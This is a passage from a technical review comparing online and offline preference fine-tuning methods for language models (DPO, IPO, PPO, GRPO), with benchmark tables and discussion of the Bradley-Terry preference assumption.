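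Low-quality responses were another possible cause of the gap. To test this, the researchers generated both responses in every pair with the final online policy, which was much better than the SFT model. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, which supports the original DPO paper's advice to sample training responses from the reference policy.

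They also tested whether offline policies generate worse responses because they rank responses less accurately. The separate preference models ranked pairs more accurately than the offline policies. But offline policies with higher ranking accuracy did not generate better responses, and the online policies generated the best responses even though they ranked the stored pairs no better than chance. This fits the proof by Razin and colleagues that a policy can learn to rank responses without learning to generate good ones.

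Online training still did better on most data sets when the researchers changed the loss to simple fine-tuning on the better of two responses. With this loss, however, offline training on the shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so the order of the data matters more for some losses than for others.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) compares training on fresh responses (on-policy sampling) with using a "negative gradient", an update that lowers the probability of worse responses. Both make training mode-seeking, meaning that it concentrates probability on some of the best responses instead of spreading it over everything in the data. DPO already has a negative gradient, so it can improve on plain imitation without fresh samples. According to Tang and colleagues, the paper found no clear gain from online training when the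 highest-reward responses were already within the range of the stored data.

Tang and colleagues left PPO out of these experiments because it needs on-policy samples by design, so it has no natural offline version. They also used older models than developers now train. Still, their results show that there can be a large gap between online and offline training even when both use the same loss and the same assumed model of preferences.

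### Online DPO against GRPO

If fresh responses are the main advantage of PPO, DPO should benefit from them too. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an early version of online DPO that used a language model as the annotator and could also use other pairwise losses, such as IPO's.

An annotator can score responses individually instead of choosing between two. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, used an AI judge this way and found that its scores agreed with human judgements more often than its choices did. Their method, which trains on these scores with weighted supervised fine-tuning, outperformed online training on AI preferences. Because the two methods differ in both feedback and loss, the improvement cannot be attributed to either one alone.

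The most useful comparison of online DPO with a reinforcement learning method comes from Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, using a separate copy of the policy to write the responses, and varied how often they updated that copy with the latest parameters. In the offline version, the initial model wrote all the responses. The online version updated the copy after every training step, and the semi-online versions updated it every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

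A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and an existing reward model scored the chat responses. GRPO used the same sources of reward. DPO used them to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one for mathematics, and the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one for chat. In the table, GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4o judges Arena-Hard.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
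|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| Semi-online DPO, 5 steps | not reported | not reported | 78.7% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3% |

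Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on Math500 and 30 on AlpacaEval 2. Both use the same loss and source of labels, so the gap comes from training on fresh responses. Semi-online versions, which use less fresh responses, did nearly as well on most tests. For chat, however, updating the copy of the model that generates responses only every 100 steps made training too unstable.

Online DPO and GRPO use the same reward and both train on fresh responses, so the main difference is the loss. On mathematics they perform about equally, given standard errors of more than 1 point on Math500. On chat, DPO leads on AlpacaEval 2 and GRPO leads on Arena-Hard. In the mathematics experiments, GRPO makes no assumption about preferences, while DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry loss, which did not visibly hurt its results. However, as with code, labels based on correctness contain no cycles or disagreement,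 so this is an easy case for the Bradley-Terry model.

On the mathematics problems, Lanchantin and colleagues also tried applying DPO to every pair of correct and incorrect answers in a group, and adding that loss to GRPO's. Neither made a substantial difference. Adding a supervised term to keep the probabilities of preferred responses from falling didn't help either, because they had not fallen much without it. Offline DPO often does lower those probabilities, so training on newly generated responses may avoid some of the displacement that Razin and colleagues describe.

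When online DPO was used to train on mathematics, response lengths sometimes collapsed if the reference policy stayed fixed. When it was used to train on chat, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, and the researchers had to correct for this when choosing which version of the model to keep. The chat-trained model's score on Math500 also fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. All of these results come from one starting model.

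### Later comparisons and cases where DPO wins

In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) found no consistent winner among offline DPO, online DPO, PPO, GRPO and related methods. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HH-RLHF and on UltraFeedback. GPT-5.2 compared each model's responses with those of its SFT model, using AlpacaEval 2 prompts for the UltraFeedback models. A separate reward model also scored the HH-RLHF responses.

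| Method | Responses | HH-RLHF win rate | HH-RLHF reward | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | stored | 84.3% | 6.6 | 68.7% |
| IPO | stored | 84.5% | 8.5 | 72.4% |
| Online DPO | fresh | 81.7% | 7.5 | 69.3% |
| Online IPO | fresh | 83.4% | 8.9 | 74.6% |
| PPO | fresh | 80.9% | 7.8 | 72.8% |
| GRPO | fresh | 81.6% | 8.2 | 73.3% |

Offline DPO beat PPO by 3.4 points on HH-RLHF when GPT-5.2 was the judge, but the reward model ranked PPO higher. PPO's win rate varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points over three seeds. PPO also did better on AlpacaEval 2. So the winner depends on the judge and data set.

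Fresh responses helped DPO much less here than in the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, possibly because the online labels came from different sources. Lanchantin and colleagues used a checking program or an existing reward model, which could provide new information about each fresh response. He and colleagues trained their reward model on preference data, so its labels could add little to what offline DPO learned from the human labels. This can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues also trained their preference model on the offline labels and still found a clear advantage for online training.

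At small KL divergences from the starting policy, offline DPO won more often than GRPO at the same divergence. As the divergence grew, DPO's win rate peaked and then fell, even though its implicit reward kept improving at ranking held-out pairs. GRPO's win rate kept rising over the range that He and colleagues tested. Longer training could therefore shift a comparison from favouring DPO to favouring GRPO.

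Like Lanchantin and colleagues, He and colleagues found that the choice of loss made little difference. When online DPO and the reinforcement learning methods used the same reward model, they achieved nearly the same reward at each KL divergence. Both over-optimised the reward model. At large divergences, the policies' implicit rewards disagreed with held-out human labels more than half the time. The paper's method, Ultra-DPO, trains on both human-labelled pairs and fresh responses, which it scores with DPO's implicit reward. It reached 87.8% on HH-RLHF and 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2, better than every other method in the table.

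Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found a larger advantage for reinforcement learning, but only on one task. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the same code for every method. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO solved 58.0% of the test problems and DPO solved 49.1%. DPO also did worse than supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions, a simpler offline method that reached 54.4%. DPO and GRPO differ in the responses, the reward and the loss, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one of these.

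On MATH, a set of harder problems, the same two models scored 26.6% and 26.5%. Li suggests that the choice of method matters most when the score depends on giving the answer in the right format. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead even on GSM8K, with 34.0% against 32.5%. Li didn't run GRPO at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the study can't show how the gap changes in larger models.

The ranking of the offline methods changed with model size. SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference policy and corrects for length, ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. Results from small models therefore don't reliably predict results from larger ones. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 methods over 3,500 runs, but Li points out that it used a single model size and so could not have detected such a reversal.

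Other small-model results show little difference between PPO and DPO. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports average scores over eight kinds of task. SmolLM-3B scored 4.84 before training, 4.94 after PPO and 4.70 after DPO. Llama 3.2 3B scored 6.33 before training, 6.23 after PPO and 6.45 after DPO. Neither method changed either model's score much, so there was little improvement to compare.

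### Paying for fresh responses

Generating fresh responses is also the main reason PPO and GRPO need more compute. At 0.5 billion parameters, Li's version of GRPO used 46 times as much compute as the best offline methods and did slightly worse. At 1.5 billion, it took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning, and each run needed two GPUs instead of one. But its accuracy on GSM8K was 3.6 percentage points higher than that of supervised fine-tuning and 8.9 points higher than that of DPO.

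Online DPO loses much of offline DPO's efficiency because it has to generate and label responses during training. It can still need less memory than GRPO, because it trains on two responses per prompt instead of a whole group. Semi-online DPO saves more time. If the copy of the model that generates responses stays fixed for 100 steps, it can generate all the responses for those steps in parallel, without waiting for the policy to train. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to help most with large models, for which generating responses takes especially large amounts of compute.

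Developers can also combine offline and online DPO. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of open models, includes separate tuning experiments for each and compares several ways of using them together. Starting with offline training, which takes less compute, could shorten the online stage, much as Ai2 runs DPO before reinforcement learning.

### Has anyone changed only the Bradley-Terry assumption?

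The table shows what each of the more informative comparisons changes. "Labels" means the source of the preferences or rewards.

| Comparison | What changes | Where Bradley-Terry enters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, PPO and DPO on chat | responses, labels, loss | both methods | PPO better |
| Tang and colleagues, online and offline IPO | responses, labels | neither method | online better |
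| Lanchantin and colleagues, online and offline DPO | responses | both methods | online better |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, GRPO and online DPO on mathematics | loss | DPO only | level |
| He and colleagues, IPO and DPO | loss | DPO's loss, and the online labels for both | IPO better, by varying amounts |
| Zhang and Ranganath, two reward sources for PPO | preference model | one source only | no reliable difference |

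Fresh responses improved results whether both methods used the Bradley-Terry model or neither did. A gap between online and offline training can therefore arise without the Bradley-Terry assumption, though the assumption could still add to it.

Replacing DPO with IPO nearly removes the Bradley-Terry assumption from the policy's loss without changing the data. In He and colleagues' experiments, IPO had a higher win rate than DPO in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 5.2 points. Li's results are less consistent. IPO was 2.6 points ahead of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 2.5 points behind at 7 billion. None of the other DPO variants Li tested at 1.5 billion parameters significantly outperformed DPO either.

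Even a consistent advantage for IPO would be hard to interpret, because its finite target for each pair also regularises training. In experiments by He and colleagues, IPO's largest lead came in online training, where a Bradley-Terry reward model supplied the labels. Such labels contain no cycles but are always certain, so the finite target is a more likely explanation than an ability to represent preferences that a single score cannot.

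Zhang and Ranganath's test is still the cleanest because they changed only the source of PPO's preferences. But none of the researchers in the table measured how far their labels departed from the Bradley-Terry model, for example with triangle-curl, so these experiments don't show what removing the assumption would do when preferences clearly violate it.
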